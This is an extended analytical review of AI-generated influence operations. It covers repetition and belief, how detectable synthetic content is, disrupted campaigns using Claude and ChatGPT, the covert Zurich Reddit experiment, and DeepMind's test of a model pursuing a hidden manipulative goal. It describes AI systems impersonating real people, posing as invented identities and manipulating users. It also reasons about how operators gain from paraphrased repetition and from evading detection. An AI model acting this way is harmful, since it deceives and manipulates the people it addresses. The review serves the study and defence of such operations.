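Most estimates of the retained effect, r, are for a single exposure, but influence operations tend to repeat their claims, often for months and through many accounts. Repetition makes statements seem truer, which is known as the illusory truth effect. If this also happens with claims that people doubted at first, the effect of seeing an item once is a poor guide to the effect of a campaign that repeats it.

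### The standard experiment and the usual explanation

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino demonstrated the effect in 1977. College students rated the validity of plausible statements in three sessions, two weeks apart. Some statements were true, such as that lithium is the lightest metal, and others were false, such as that the capybara is the largest marsupial (it is a rodent). Some of the statements appeared in every session, and the rest were new each time. Hassan and Barber (2021) recount in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* that ratings of the repeated statements rose with each session, whether they were true or false.

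Most later experiments have two phases. Participants first read a list of statements, often while rating how interesting each one is. Minutes or weeks later, they rate the truth of a mixture of old and new statements. The effect is the difference between the average truth ratings of the old and new statements. Researchers usually vary which statements each participant sees in the first phase, so that the difference can't come from the statements themselves.

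The usual explanation is processing fluency, the ease with which people take something in. A familiar statement is easier to process, and people treat that ease as a sign of truth. They also give higher truth ratings to statements in a readable font or in clear speech, even without repetition. This habit can be sensible. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025) point out in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* that people mostly hear things from friends, colleagues and news sources they trust, so a claim they have met before may well be more likely to be true. An operator can exploit the habit by making a false claim familiar.

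Repetition reliably makes statements seem truer, but the average effect is small. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Repetition raised truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44), after correcting for small studies' tendency to report large effects. That would lift a typical statement to about the 64th percentile of new ones. For news headlines, which are closer to what operations publish, the increase was only 0.17 standard deviations (0.01 to 0.34), which would lift a typical headline to about the 57th percentile. Both figures describe the gain from a single earlier exposure, because the review excluded experiments that showed a statement several times before the test.

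### How belief grows with each exposure

Almost all earlier experiments had used three repetitions or fewer, so Hassan and Barber tried many more. They showed participants in the United States obscure but true trivia statements, such as how long a giraffe's pregnancy lasts. Each showing lasted four seconds. A week later, the participants rated from 1 to 6 how truthful they found these statements and a set of new ones. The first experiment had 51 participants and the second 57.

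| Earlier exposures | Mean truth rating, first experiment | Mean truth rating, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | not tested |
| 5 | 4.49 | not tested |
| 7 | 4.49 | not tested |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | not tested | 4.72 |
| 27 | not tested | 4.87 |

In the second experiment, the first exposure added 0.62 points, the next eight together added 0.52, and the last eighteen added 0.09. Hassan and Barber describe the curve as logarithmic, with each exposure adding less than the one before, and they found no significant gains beyond nine exposures. A test that showed each statement once would have measured a little over half the effect of nine exposures.

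The same curve suggests that repeatedly showing one message to the same people is often a poor use of posts. Suppose an operator can obtain 900,000 views. If 900,000 people each see the claim once, and each view has the effect measured in the second experiment, the total gain is 900,000 × 0.62, or 558,000 rating points. If 100,000 people each see it nine times, the total is 100,000 × 1.14, or 114,000. Reaching new people therefore produces about five times the total gain. Repetition makes more sense when the audience is small and fixed, such as the members of one Facebook group, or when a slight shift in belief would not change what anyone does.

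Repetition can also reveal an operator's intent to persuade. Hassan and Barber describe an experiment by Koch and Zerback, who placed the claim that microcredits had reduced poverty one, three, five or seven times in a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit system. Repetition made the claim more believable, but it also led readers to see the interview as an attempt to persuade them, which reduced their trust in the speaker and, in turn, their belief in the claim. Hassan and Barber used trivia on a plain background, which gives readers no such reason for suspicion, so their curve may overstate how much an operator gains from obvious repetition.

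### Claims that people had reason to doubt

For detectability, the most important question is whether repetition still works on people who have been told not to trust the content. Pennycook, Cannon and Rand (2018) tested this in *Prior Exposure Increases Perceived Accuracy of Fake News*. They showed 949 participants political headlines formatted as Facebook posts, half real and half invented. Some participants saw the invented headlines tagged "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". After about a minute of other questions, everyone rated the accuracy of the headlines they had seen, along with new ones, from 1 to 4.

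Seeing an invented headline once raised its rating by about 0.14 points without the tag and about 0.10 points with it, and the two gains did not differ significantly. About three quarters of the repetition effect therefore remained despite an explicit warning. The warning also made participants more sceptical of invented headlines they had not seen before. Previously seen headlines with the tag were rated about 1.71, almost the same as new headlines in the group that saw no tags (1.69). Measured against this second baseline, which corresponds to the one in the formula for r, the warning roughly cancelled the gain from earlier exposure.

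In another experiment, Pennycook and colleagues also invited participants back after a week. Among those who had seen the warning tags, invented headlines they had already seen twice scored 1.67, and new ones scored 1.60. This analysis covered only headlines that participants had not known before the experiment. When the researchers included previously known headlines in their analysis of the first session, the tag did eliminate the effect of repetition, possibly because people who already knew a story remembered the warning better.

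Studies of distrusted sources found similar results. Pennycook and colleagues describe an experiment by Begg and colleagues in which participants learned that all the male speakers, or all the female ones, were lying. Participants later rated the liars' statements as truer than new ones. Bell and colleagues showed 527 people claims about invented products, labelling some as advertising and others as the results of scientific studies. About a minute later, participants rated repeated claims as truer than new ones, and they did not rate the repeated advertising claims significantly lower than the other repeated claims. It made no difference whether advertising made up 20% or 60% of what they had read.

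The pooled evidence is less discouraging. In Ye and colleagues' meta-analysis, signs that a statement was false reversed the average effect, and people judged repeated statements less true than new ones (−0.18). Telling participants afterwards which statements had been false worked best (−1.12). Information that a source was unreliable also worked (−0.73), despite the results of Begg and Bell. Labels marking statements as false had no reliable effect (0.04, confidence interval −0.29 to 0.38). The ranking is tentative because only five results concerned these labels and only seven concerned corrections given afterwards.

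Memory may explain part of the disagreement. A warning can help only if people still recall it when they judge the claim, and Bell and colleagues note that memory for sources is fragile. Someone who recognises a post as fake in March may therefore find its claim familiar in May without remembering that the post was fake. If so, values of r measured minutes after exposure would be too low for a long campaign. This is an inference, since the warnings in these experiments were about truth or trustworthiness, not AI. But a reader who learns only that AI wrote a claim has less reason to reject it than one who learns that fact-checkers dispute it, so an AI label seems unlikely to protect better against repetition.

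Familiarity can also affect what people do with a claim they reject. *Distractions, analytical thinking and falling for fake news* reports Effron and Raj's finding that people thought it less wrong to pass on a headline labelled as false after seeing it up to four times, even when they did not believe it. Recognising a fake may therefore do less to slow its spread when people keep encountering it.

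### Images and deepfakes seen before

Repetition can also change the judgment that detection tests measure. Grinfeld, De keersmaecker and colleagues (2026), in *Registered report*, showed participants genuine and AI-generated images, then asked them to judge some of these images alongside new ones. (For a registered report, a journal reviews the study plan before data collection.) Participants judged whether each image depicted a real object or event, according to Tel Aviv University's *Seeing Is Believing?*. They found repeated images more credible than new ones, whether a camera or an AI had produced them. The effect was stronger among people who were generally more sceptical of the images.

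A detection rate from a first viewing may therefore overstate how many people will recognise the same image later. Because genuine images gained credibility too, the change looks more like response bias than a loss of the ability to tell the two apart. Suppose viewers at first flag 60% of synthetic images and 30% of genuine ones as synthetic. If repetition shifts their judgments by 0.3 standard deviations towards "real", they will flag only about 48% of the synthetic images and 20% of the genuine ones. Their overall accuracy hardly changes, falling from 65% to 64%. But if an image has no effect on people who recognise it as synthetic, the share of its effect that remains rises from 40% to 52%. The size of the shift is only illustrative, but an evaluator who reports accuracy alone could miss this change.

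Repeated viewing also makes people more likely to discover that an image is fake, because each encounter is another chance to notice a strange hand, read a sceptical comment or see a fact-check. If viewers had an independent 30% chance of spotting a flaw each time, 66% would have spotted it after three viewings. Real viewings are not independent, since a person who overlooks a flaw once will probably overlook it again, and familiarity may make them look less closely. Which effect is stronger will depend on how visible the flaws are and whether corrections are shared along with the image.

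Detection tests may also suppress the repetition effect that evaluators need to measure. Ye and colleagues found an effect of 0.47 when participants only read or listened to statements at first exposure, but 0.10, not significantly different from zero, when participants also had to judge whether the statements were true. *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure* reports the same pattern for news headlines: earlier exposure raised accuracy ratings among people who had first rated how interesting the headlines were, but not among those who had first rated how truthful they were. Asking whether an image is synthetic might put people on guard in a similar way. To measure detection after repeated exposure, evaluators should therefore let participants scroll past the items first and ask about them only at the end. Judging truth early may also protect people only briefly,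 as Bell and colleagues cite a study in which the repetition effect returned after a week.

The largest study of repeated exposure to deepfakes asked people about the truth of the videos' claims, not whether the videos were AI-generated. NTU Singapore's *Repeated exposure to deepfakes makes you more likely to believe their claims* (2025) describes the research, led by Saifuddin Ahmed, with 8,070 participants in eight countries: China, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand, the United States and Vietnam. Participants watched four viral deepfakes, of Kim Kardashian, Mark Zuckerberg, Vladimir Putin and Tom Cruise. Those who had already seen a video on social media were more likely to believe its claim. The link was stronger among people who relied mainly on social media for news, and higher cognitive ability did not weaken it.

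Ahmed's team attributes this to the illusory truth effect, but the study can't establish that because participants' earlier exposure happened in their own lives and wasn't randomly assigned. People who come across viral deepfakes may follow less reliable accounts, or may have been more willing to believe such claims from the start. Where exposure is self-reported, people who find a claim plausible may also be more likely to think they have seen the video before. Grinfeld's experiment avoids these problems because the researchers controlled which images participants saw twice. The survey is still useful because it covers real viral videos and mostly Asian countries, whereas nearly all the research in Ye and colleagues' meta-analysis comes from Europe and North America.

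### What cheap variation might add

A test that shows each item once measures the quality of single items. It can't measure how people respond when they see the same claim many times, in different wordings and from what appear to be different strangers. A language model makes this kind of repetition easy to produce, and it may help an operator even if each post is mediocre.

The evidence suggests that repetition still makes a statement seem truer when the wording changes. In Ye and colleagues' meta-analysis, perceived truth rose by 0.63 standard deviations for statements repeated in different words with the same meaning, compared with 0.36 for exact repetition. The difference was not significant, and only 16 of the 366 results involved rewording, so there is no good reason to think that paraphrases work better. The meaning does have to stay consistent, according to research that Ye and colleagues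 cite. Repeating the same names and subjects in claims that contradict each other does not make any of the claims seem truer, so a model that drifts from the message while rephrasing it would waste some of the operator's posts.

If paraphrases keep the effect, they could remove two disadvantages of copying. Readers who see different wordings from different accounts have less reason to suspect a persuasion attempt than Koch and Zerback's readers did, and investigators lose the duplicated text that has exposed many networks. Both advantages are inferences from separate findings. They could hold even if readers can recognise a single post as AI-written, although a reader who recognises all nine would presumably stop treating them as the views of nine people.

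Several things could make repetition weaker in practice than in the laboratory:

- Participants in these experiments look at every item, while people scrolling through a feed may barely notice a post.
- Most experiments last minutes or weeks. In the results with delays of more than a week, Ye and colleagues found an average effect of 0.25, with a confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.44, which says little about campaigns that last for years.
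- Some claims are too absurd to benefit. Pennycook and colleagues found no gain for statements such as "The earth is a perfect square", although Hassan and Barber cite another study that did find one for such statements.

Higher truth ratings may also leave behaviour unchanged. *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions* reports an experiment in which repeated exposure made invented anti-vaccine headlines seem more accurate (by 0.33 standard deviations) but had no corresponding effect on people's intentions to get vaccinated. In Pennycook and colleagues' main experiment, seeing invented headlines once before nearly doubled the number of participants who rated them as accurate on average, but only from 38 to 73 out of 949. An increase of that size would be of little use to an operator who needs a majority, but it might be enough for one who needs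 a few dozen believers in every thousand people.

Averages also hide large differences between people. In two experiments with 113 and 430 participants, De keersmaecker, Wiernik and colleagues (2025), in *Truth by repetition reliably differs between people over time*, found that the effect ranged from practically absent to large, and that these differences were stable over 33 days. They found no one whom repetition consistently made more sceptical. Mattavelli, Béna and colleagues (2024), in *People underestimate the influence of repetition on truth judgments*, found that people underestimate this influence, and do so more for themselves than for others. Asking participants whether seeing a claim again would affect them is therefore no substitute for showing it to them again.

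Experiments with repeated exposure are slow and lose participants between sessions, so evaluators may be tempted to use simulated people instead. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) tested whether language models playing social media users show the same effect. Each model scrolled through five short feeds that all contained the same post, then rated that post's claim and three new claims from 1 to 7. The researchers collected 336,000 ratings of truth, importance, interest and sentiment from four small models.

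Repetition raised truth ratings by 0.98 points in Google's Gemma and 1.01 in Alibaba's Qwen, but by only 0.10 in Meta's Llama, and it made no significant difference in OpenAI's GPT-5-nano. It raised Qwen's importance ratings even more than its truth ratings, which suggests a general preference for familiar material rather than an effect specific to truth. The other posts in the feed accounted for about as much of the variation in ratings as the claim itself. Repetition could therefore look powerful or useless in a simulated campaign, depending on which model simulated the audience. An evaluator would first need results from people to choose the right model, but the simulation was supposed to replace those results.

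## What real influence operations show

Experiments can estimate how many viewers recognise synthetic content and how much it still affects them, but they can't show whether anyone would have come across it outside the experiment. Records of real operations give at least a rough idea of whether people did. However, they seldom show whether the audience noticed the AI, and almost none include a measured effect on people's beliefs.

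### DC Weekly before and after it adopted AI

DC Weekly, the Russian site that posed as an American newspaper, comes closest to a natural experiment because its operators switched to AI on a known date. Wack and colleagues analysed 22,889 articles it published between April and November 2023. Until 20 September the site copied stories almost word for word, largely from the American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. After that a language model rewrote them, and daily output rose to about 2.4 times its earlier level. The site had published less in the two months before the switch, so the researchers used the busier months before that as the baseline to avoid overstating AI's effect on output.

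The site also covered more subjects after the switch, and the researchers' measure of topic diversity rose from 0.29 to 0.45. It had previously depended on a few partisan outlets that shared its slant, but with a language model it could add that slant to mainstream news.

In a survey experiment, the AI-assisted articles were no less persuasive than the site's earlier articles, which were partisan journalism by human writers, and the site seemed no less credible. AI therefore seems to have given the operators more articles on more subjects, each about as persuasive as before. A test of whether readers could spot the AI text would not have measured the increase in volume or range. Wack and colleagues can't rule out that something else in the operation changed at the same time.

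On the first day of the switch, one article carried a note that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it, and others included remarks about the slant the model had been told to adopt. Any reader could have seen these notes, but the site kept publishing through November and was exposed in December. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of Congress, repeated its invented story about the Ukrainian president's yachts. Some of them may not have believed it, and that number doesn't show how much the AI-written articles around the story helped it spread.

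Slips like these are more useful to investigators than to readers. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) also used leaked prompts, along with repeated text, as evidence that a language model had written a collection of propaganda articles.

### Operations that AI companies found

In April 2025 Anthropic reported on an operation that had used its Claude models to run about 100 political personas on Facebook and X for paying clients. According to the company, the personas engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their content went viral. The number of accounts engaged is weak evidence of influence, since a persona can "engage" with someone by liking or answering a post, whether or not that person reads the reply. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1054* adds that Anthropic banned the accounts behind the misuse it reported that month but could not confirm what happened downstream.

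Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It rates eight of them on how far their content spread, using a scale from 1 (a single community on one platform) to 6.

| Operation | Who found it | Known reach | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-run radio content in the Central African Republic | Tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner | Daily FM broadcasts, Telegram, local news outlets | 4 |
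| Iranian state propaganda institutions | Anthropic | Several platforms, including channels aligned with the Revolutionary Guards | 3 |
| Invented news for rural Bangladesh | Anthropic | Videos on several channels, no sign of a wider audience | 3 |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, directed from the United Arab Emirates | Anthropic | About 300 fake influencer accounts, effect on policy unconfirmed | 3 |
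| About 70 fake news sites run by a French advertising agency | Anthropic | 8,913 articles, most with little observable engagement | 2 |
| Election platform aimed at Malaysia | Anthropic | About 1,000 fake accounts, unverified view counts in the millions | 2 |
| Network linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group | Anthropic | The group's own media and private chats | 2 |
| Kenyan political posts | Tip from OpenAI | No real audience | 1 |
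| Russian state-media newsrooms | Anthropic | From a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to text read on air | None given |

In Kenya, a single operator produced posts in batches of 50 and had Claude make them sound like spontaneous remarks by ordinary citizens, but Anthropic concluded that the posts reached no real people. The operator in the Central African Republic also tried to remove signs of AI from the text, but this material went out every day on Radio Lengo Songo, a station that the Russian mercenary company Wagner had created and funded. Across the nine cases, most content drew little or no real engagement, and content reached the most people where state media distributed it.

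None of the nine investigations began because a reader complained that something sounded like AI, partly because Anthropic sees what operators ask its models to do but not how audiences react. But the evidence linking the 70 news sites was also unrelated to the quality of the writing: the sites shared hosting, and on one day in September 2025 they published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other.

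Still, several operators worked to make their text look human, which suggests that they think detection would hurt them. They may worry less about readers than about platforms, whose software and investigators can remove a whole network. The operators' effort gives evaluators a reason not to dismiss detectability altogether.

Detection could matter most in an operation with few targets. The Iranian opposition network used Claude to impersonate a real activist in live political conversations with his contacts, some inside Iran. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise an AI was involved. The operation scores only 2 for spread, but it also built profiles of people in Iran that included their arrest histories, so each of them faced possible serious harm. One contact who recognised the deception could have warned the others.

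In the campaign directed from the United Arab Emirates, an operator used Claude to write testimony for two people to give at the United Nations Human Rights Council. Delegates who hear a person speak have no reason to ask whether a machine wrote the speech, and they may be the only audience the operator needs. It is unclear whether the testimony reached them. Anthropic's overview describes testimony delivered in a live session, but its account of the case says the company could not confirm that any testimony reached its intended audience.

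OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) compares AI-generated posts from the same batch, which were roughly similar in quality. Some received tens of thousands of views, while others received almost none. OpenAI attributes the difference mainly to the popularity of the accounts that posted them. Nobody assigned posts to accounts at random, so operators may have given their best posts to their most popular accounts. Even so, a gap that large within a single batch is hard to explain by how human the writing seemed.

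The same report describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help, as part of an effort with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. An organisation of that size can use other models or write the posts itself, so the detectability of any one model's output probably makes little difference to what the organisation can do.

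### Crude fakes that circulate anyway

If detectability protected audiences well, we would expect operators to avoid material that looks synthetic, or audiences to ignore it. Operators don't always avoid it. In *Cheap Tricks* (2025), the social media analysis company Graphika examined nine operations, including some linked to Russia and China, and found that they routinely used generative AI. Much of the output was low-quality "slop" that drew little engagement.

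Low engagement with crude AI content may reflect the lack of an audience rather than people ignoring it because it looked artificial. Similar operations struggled before they had AI. Goldstein and Lohn (2023) noted in *Finding Language Models in Influence Operations* that the Chinese operation Spamouflage often got little traction with copied and pasted text that people could have written.

A recent China-linked operation fits this pattern. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes how it tried to exploit American worries about data centres and energy prices. The report also reproduces an AI-edited picture of a data centre that a probably inauthentic account had posted on X. OpenAI found no evidence that the material had spread beyond the operation's own activity. The worries were real and widely shared, but the operators had no audience of their own.

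Crude fakes can also become very popular. Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, studied 112 items that the British fact-checking charity Full Fact had investigated between January 2025 and March 2026. All were false or misleading, and Full Fact had raised the possibility that AI was involved in each. There were 66 videos and 46 still images. AI was suspected in the picture alone in 26 of the videos, in the sound alone in 21 and in both in 19. Many of the videos showed or imitated politicians announcing policies that did not exist, such as a limit of two flights a year.

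Fact-checkers found visible or audible glitches in 68 of the 112 items, including a soldier with three hands. All 112 together had tens of millions of views, and 22 of them had at least a million each. Visible flaws did not keep fakes from spreading, although some may be obvious only to a fact-checker looking for them.

Not all of these items came from influence operations. The people behind them included declared satirists, scammers, supporters of the Reform UK party and probably some who only wanted income from popular posts. But many fake announcements attributed to Keir Starmer, then prime minister, followed an almost identical template. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues take this as a sign of an organised operation or of people copying one another.

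### Why most of the British fakes seemed harmless

Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues then assessed whether each item could contribute to a specific harm, such as a riot, a fraud or damage to someone's health. They did not count a false belief as a harm in itself. Their model is a series of questions, and an item drops out at the first one it fails.

| Reason for dropping out | Items that drop out | Items left |
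|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 112 |
| Only narrowly inaccurate | 17 | 95 |
| Acting on the claim would have no serious consequences | 19 | 76 |
| Too few people believed it | 24 | 52 |
| Believers lacked the means or motive to act | 6 | 46 |

Of the 112 items, 66 had little or no potential for a specific harm. The most common reason was disbelief, and in some cases recognising the AI clearly contributed to it. A video of a cruise ship dumping human waste into the sea had more than 1.8 million views, but the responses were overwhelmingly sceptical, and people called it AI-generated fake news. The researchers judged that the video would do real damage only if thousands of people changed how they treated cruise companies, and they saw no sign of this.

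Even here, reach could offset much of the protection. If 95% of those views came from people who recognised the fake, the other 5% would still amount to 90,000 views. The true share is unknown, because people who write sceptical comments may not be typical of viewers who don't comment.

The other 42 items dropped out for reasons unrelated to whether people believed them. Two of them, for example, could fool viewers completely without doing much harm. One was an AI-generated image of Venezuela's president in American custody. He really was in custody, so viewers who took the image for a photograph still learned something true. The other was a fake video of Hurricane Melissa. Many people believed it, but most of them lived outside the storm's path and had no decision to make.

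Of the 76 items that were substantially false and about something consequential, 52 had enough believers to pass the third test. At least eight of these 52 must have contained glitches, since fact-checkers found glitches in 68 items and only 60 items did not pass. The true number is probably much higher. An audience can therefore believe an item even when a fact-checker can point to a flaw in it.

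The number of views was also a poor guide to harm. More than half of the items with over a million views had little or no potential to cause harm. A fake video in which the Conservative politician George Freeman announced that he was joining Reform UK had only about 2,000 views, but it came up at Prime Minister's Questions in Parliament.

These results concern potential harm, and the researchers stress that they have not shown that any of it happened. They judged belief largely from public responses. An earlier independent review had warned that such complex judgments could be inconsistent, so the team reviewed its findings against a common standard. The sample also favours claims that Full Fact thought worth checking, so the harmless share is probably larger among all AI fakes online than in the sample.

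### Is distribution the bottleneck?

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023) that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. False stories were already plentiful, they wrote, yet most people saw few of them because consumption was concentrated in a small group who wanted them. They thought that producing more misinformation would not increase demand for it. Making it more convincing would have little effect either, since people who make misinformation could already produce convincing fakes with ordinary editing software and usually saw no need to. They also doubted that tailoring messages to individuals would make a large difference, partly because each message still has to reach the right person.

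The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) found little evidence on whether large disinformation campaigns work, with or without AI. It also raised the possibility that distribution limits such campaigns more than the quality of the fakes does.

This argument undermines both inferences from detectability. If convincing falsehoods were never scarce, a model that produces undetectable text removes an obstacle that hardly existed. The Kenyan posts fit this part of the argument. And if audiences choose falsehoods because they like the message, a visible flaw won't necessarily put them off, which fits the popular British fakes.

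People whom Daepp and colleagues interviewed in Taiwan and India had expected a flood of deceptive deepfakes in the 2024 elections but saw relatively few. Daepp and colleagues attribute this to creators' fear of legal trouble and reputational damage, and to whether the content suited its social context, more than to limits on quality, cost or distribution. Such fears do little to restrain a foreign operator, who, unlike an Indian campaign consultant, doesn't have to keep working in the country. Daepp and colleagues see the main risk in efficiency, because AI helps operators work in more languages and media and escape detection by people and software. On this view, detectability matters as one of several factors that affect how efficiently an operator can work.

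Operators can also use someone else's audience or build their own. An AI-generated image of masked men with axes in a Birmingham hospital, an incident that never happened, received more than 1.7 million views after Elon Musk shared it. The Malaysian platform tried to build an audience with about 1,000 fake accounts. If AI makes such accounts cheaper to run, it could ease the bottleneck that Simon, Altay and Mercier describe. So far there is little sign of this. Anthropic found no evidence that the Malaysian material had spread into real communities. Dashboards recorded millions of views, but they belonged to the operator, who was selling the service.

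Another objection is that an operation may need to reach only one person. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues give the example of a theory, published in an academic journal, that HIV does not cause AIDS. In 2000 very few South Africans had heard of it, but President Thabo Mbeki had, and he changed the country's health policy with disastrous results. Studies of average news consumption would have missed this almost entirely.

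The distribution argument is therefore strongest for campaigns that try to change mass opinion through public posts, where the failures are numerous and well documented. It applies much less to private conversations, committee testimony or a false document that reaches a minister.

### Missing operations and unmeasured effects

Public records include only operations that somebody discovered, and these are unlikely to be typical. In 2023, thousands of Twitter accounts posted a standard refusal message from ChatGPT, evidently because nobody had checked the text. Goldstein and Lohn argue that campaigns with such mistakes are probably among the worst and the easiest to find. They expect competent operators to filter out refusal messages and move to models whose providers do not monitor them.

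A hypothetical example shows how misleading the public record could be if investigators find careless operations more often than careful ones. Suppose that 4 of 80 careless operations (5%) and 10 of 20 careful ones (50%) reach a large audience, so 14 of the 100 succeed. If investigators find 90% of the careless operations and 10% of the careful ones, they will know of 74 operations, only about 6% of which will have succeeded. The public record would then make influence operations look less than half as successful as they are, and most of the content in it would be the kind that people can spot.

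The bias can also run the other way. Material that reaches millions attracts journalists and fact-checkers, while many failed campaigns go unnoticed. Nobody knows which bias is larger, because the total number of operations is unknown.

Reports from AI companies have their own biases. Anthropic says it chose notable and novel cases, not typical ones, and it rates their spread itself. It stopped several operations before they could build an audience, so their low ratings reflect its intervention as well as the operators' abilities. Once content leaves its service, Anthropic can't observe it directly and relies on public research and data from other companies. Like OpenAI, it also has a commercial interest in showing that it catches misuse. But these companies can see how an operator used a model and what the operator hoped to achieve, which outsiders almost never can.

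Views and shares don't measure belief. An operator can buy or fake them. The Malaysian platform, for example, received a request for a million artificial views for the prime minister's account. Real views are also ambiguous because viewers may be mocking the content, as they did with the cruise ship video.

Research has done little to fill the gap. Of 86 publications, Lai and colleagues found nine that claimed to measure impact and two more that suggested ways to measure effects on a whole society, for example by tracking trust over time. They point out that estimating what AI has added requires a baseline from before operators adopted it, but most research on known operations consists of separate case studies that weren't designed to be comparable. DC Weekly is valuable because its archive provides such a baseline, though the archive only shows what the site published, not who read it.

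### An undisclosed experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich measured persuasion in the field by secretly posting more than 1,700 AI-generated comments on the Reddit forum r/changemyview over several months in 2024 and 2025. Users of the forum post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their view. Some of the AI-generated comments were written in the voices of invented people, including a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. For some comments, the researchers first used a second model to guess the original poster's age, gender, politics and other traits from their earlier posts.

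In a draft of their results, the researchers reported that the AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human ones, and that users never raised concerns that AI might have written those comments. By both measures, this operation was more successful than nearly all those that AI companies have described. It also didn't need to find an audience, because people on the forum had asked for counterarguments.

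The comparison with human commenters is imperfect because the researchers did not randomly assign users to receive human or AI replies, and ordinary commenters include people who write a hasty line or two. A delta is a public courtesy as well as a report of a changed mind, and it doesn't show how long the change lasts. Users of this forum are unusually willing to reconsider, so the rates would probably be lower elsewhere.

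The experiment also does not show that the comments worked because nobody detected them, since it had no comparison group of users who knew that AI had written the replies. The labelling experiments suggest that general arguments would have kept most of their persuasive effect if users had known. A personal story of rape or racism would probably have lost much more, because its weight depends on a real person having lived through it.

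The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, after the researchers told them about it. The moderators objected that users had not consented, that the forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments and that the invented identities were manipulative. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The researchers replied that they had read every comment before posting it, and that the risk of such manipulation was important enough to justify breaking the rule. The university's ethics commission had advised them to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The university later issued a warning to the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

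Much of the dispute was about whether the deception was necessary. People behave differently when they know they are in a study, which is a good reason to test persuasion in the field. But the moderators pointed out that OpenAI had already used discussions from the same forum to compare its models' arguments with human ones, without experimenting on users who had not agreed to take part.

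## Tests of persuasion and of whole campaigns

The Reddit experiment measured whether AI-written comments changed people's minds, which is much closer to the harm than whether anyone could tell that AI had written them. But the researchers ran it on people who had never agreed to take part. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have built tests that avoid this problem. In Google DeepMind's test, paid volunteers talk with a model that has a hidden goal. In Anthropic's, a model runs a whole campaign on simulated social media. University researchers have also built simulations. Like detectability, these tests are still proxies, and researchers need to check whether a higher score means that an operator could achieve more.

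### Google DeepMind's manipulation study

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The experiments covered public policy, personal finance and health, and had 10,101 participants across the United States, the United Kingdom and India. The researchers define manipulation as persuasion that gets around people's ability to reason, for example by exploiting their biases or misrepresenting facts. Because attempts at manipulation can fail, they measured how often the model used manipulative techniques separately from how often participants changed their beliefs or behaviour.

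Each participant first rated their view of a topic from 0 to 100. About a third then discussed it with a manipulative version of the model, instructed to pursue a hidden goal using specific manipulative techniques. Another third talked to a goal-only version, which also had a hidden goal, but its instructions did not mention those techniques and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. Conversations in both groups lasted at least five exchanges. The rest were a control group, who turned over on-screen cards with arguments for one side instead of talking to an AI. Everyone then rated their view again.

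After that, participants had two chances to act on their view. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus payment ($3 in the United States) to a campaign group. In the finance experiments, where they had divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, they could ask to see a financial adviser or stake a bonus on their choice. In the health experiments, where they had compared two food supplements, they could consult a health adviser or give up some of their bonus for a trial supply. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, but participants learned this only at the end, so they chose believing that real money was at stake.

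The study counts how many people changed their beliefs, not how far they moved. If a participant started on the opposite side from the model or the cards, the researchers recorded a "flipped" belief only when the second rating crossed the midpoint of 50. A move from 45 to 55 counts as a flip, but a move from 10 to 49 does not. For participants who started neutral or on the same side, the researchers recorded whether the belief grew stronger. The table shows where the groups differed significantly.

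| Subject | Belief strengthened | Belief flipped | Action without money | Action with money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both AI versions beat the cards | Both AI versions beat the cards | Both AI versions beat the cards (petition) | No significant difference (donation) |
| Finance | Both AI versions beat the cards, and the manipulative version beat the goal-only one | Both AI versions beat the cards | No significant difference (adviser) | Both AI versions beat the cards (staking the bonus) |
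| Health | The cards beat the goal-only version | The manipulative version beat the cards and the goal-only version | No significant difference (adviser) | No significant difference (trial supply) |

At least one AI version beat the cards on five of the six belief measures, but on only two of the six behaviour measures. Measuring only beliefs would therefore have overstated the model's power. One of the two behavioural results is also ambiguous. In the finance experiments, participants staked their bonus on whatever split they had chosen, so a higher staking rate may partly mean that the conversation made them more confident, whichever fund they preferred.

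The researchers had told the finance and health participants that they were testing an AI platform, so the detection rate, d, was close to 1 for those who talked to the model. The model still changed their beliefs about the funds and led more of them to stake money. However, they did not know that the model had a goal. This is consistent with the chatbot experiment in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, in which an AI label made no difference but disclosing the intent to persuade did.

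The results also depend on what the AI had to beat. Akbulut and colleagues express its advantage as an odds ratio:

[a / (1 − a)] / [c / (1 − c)]

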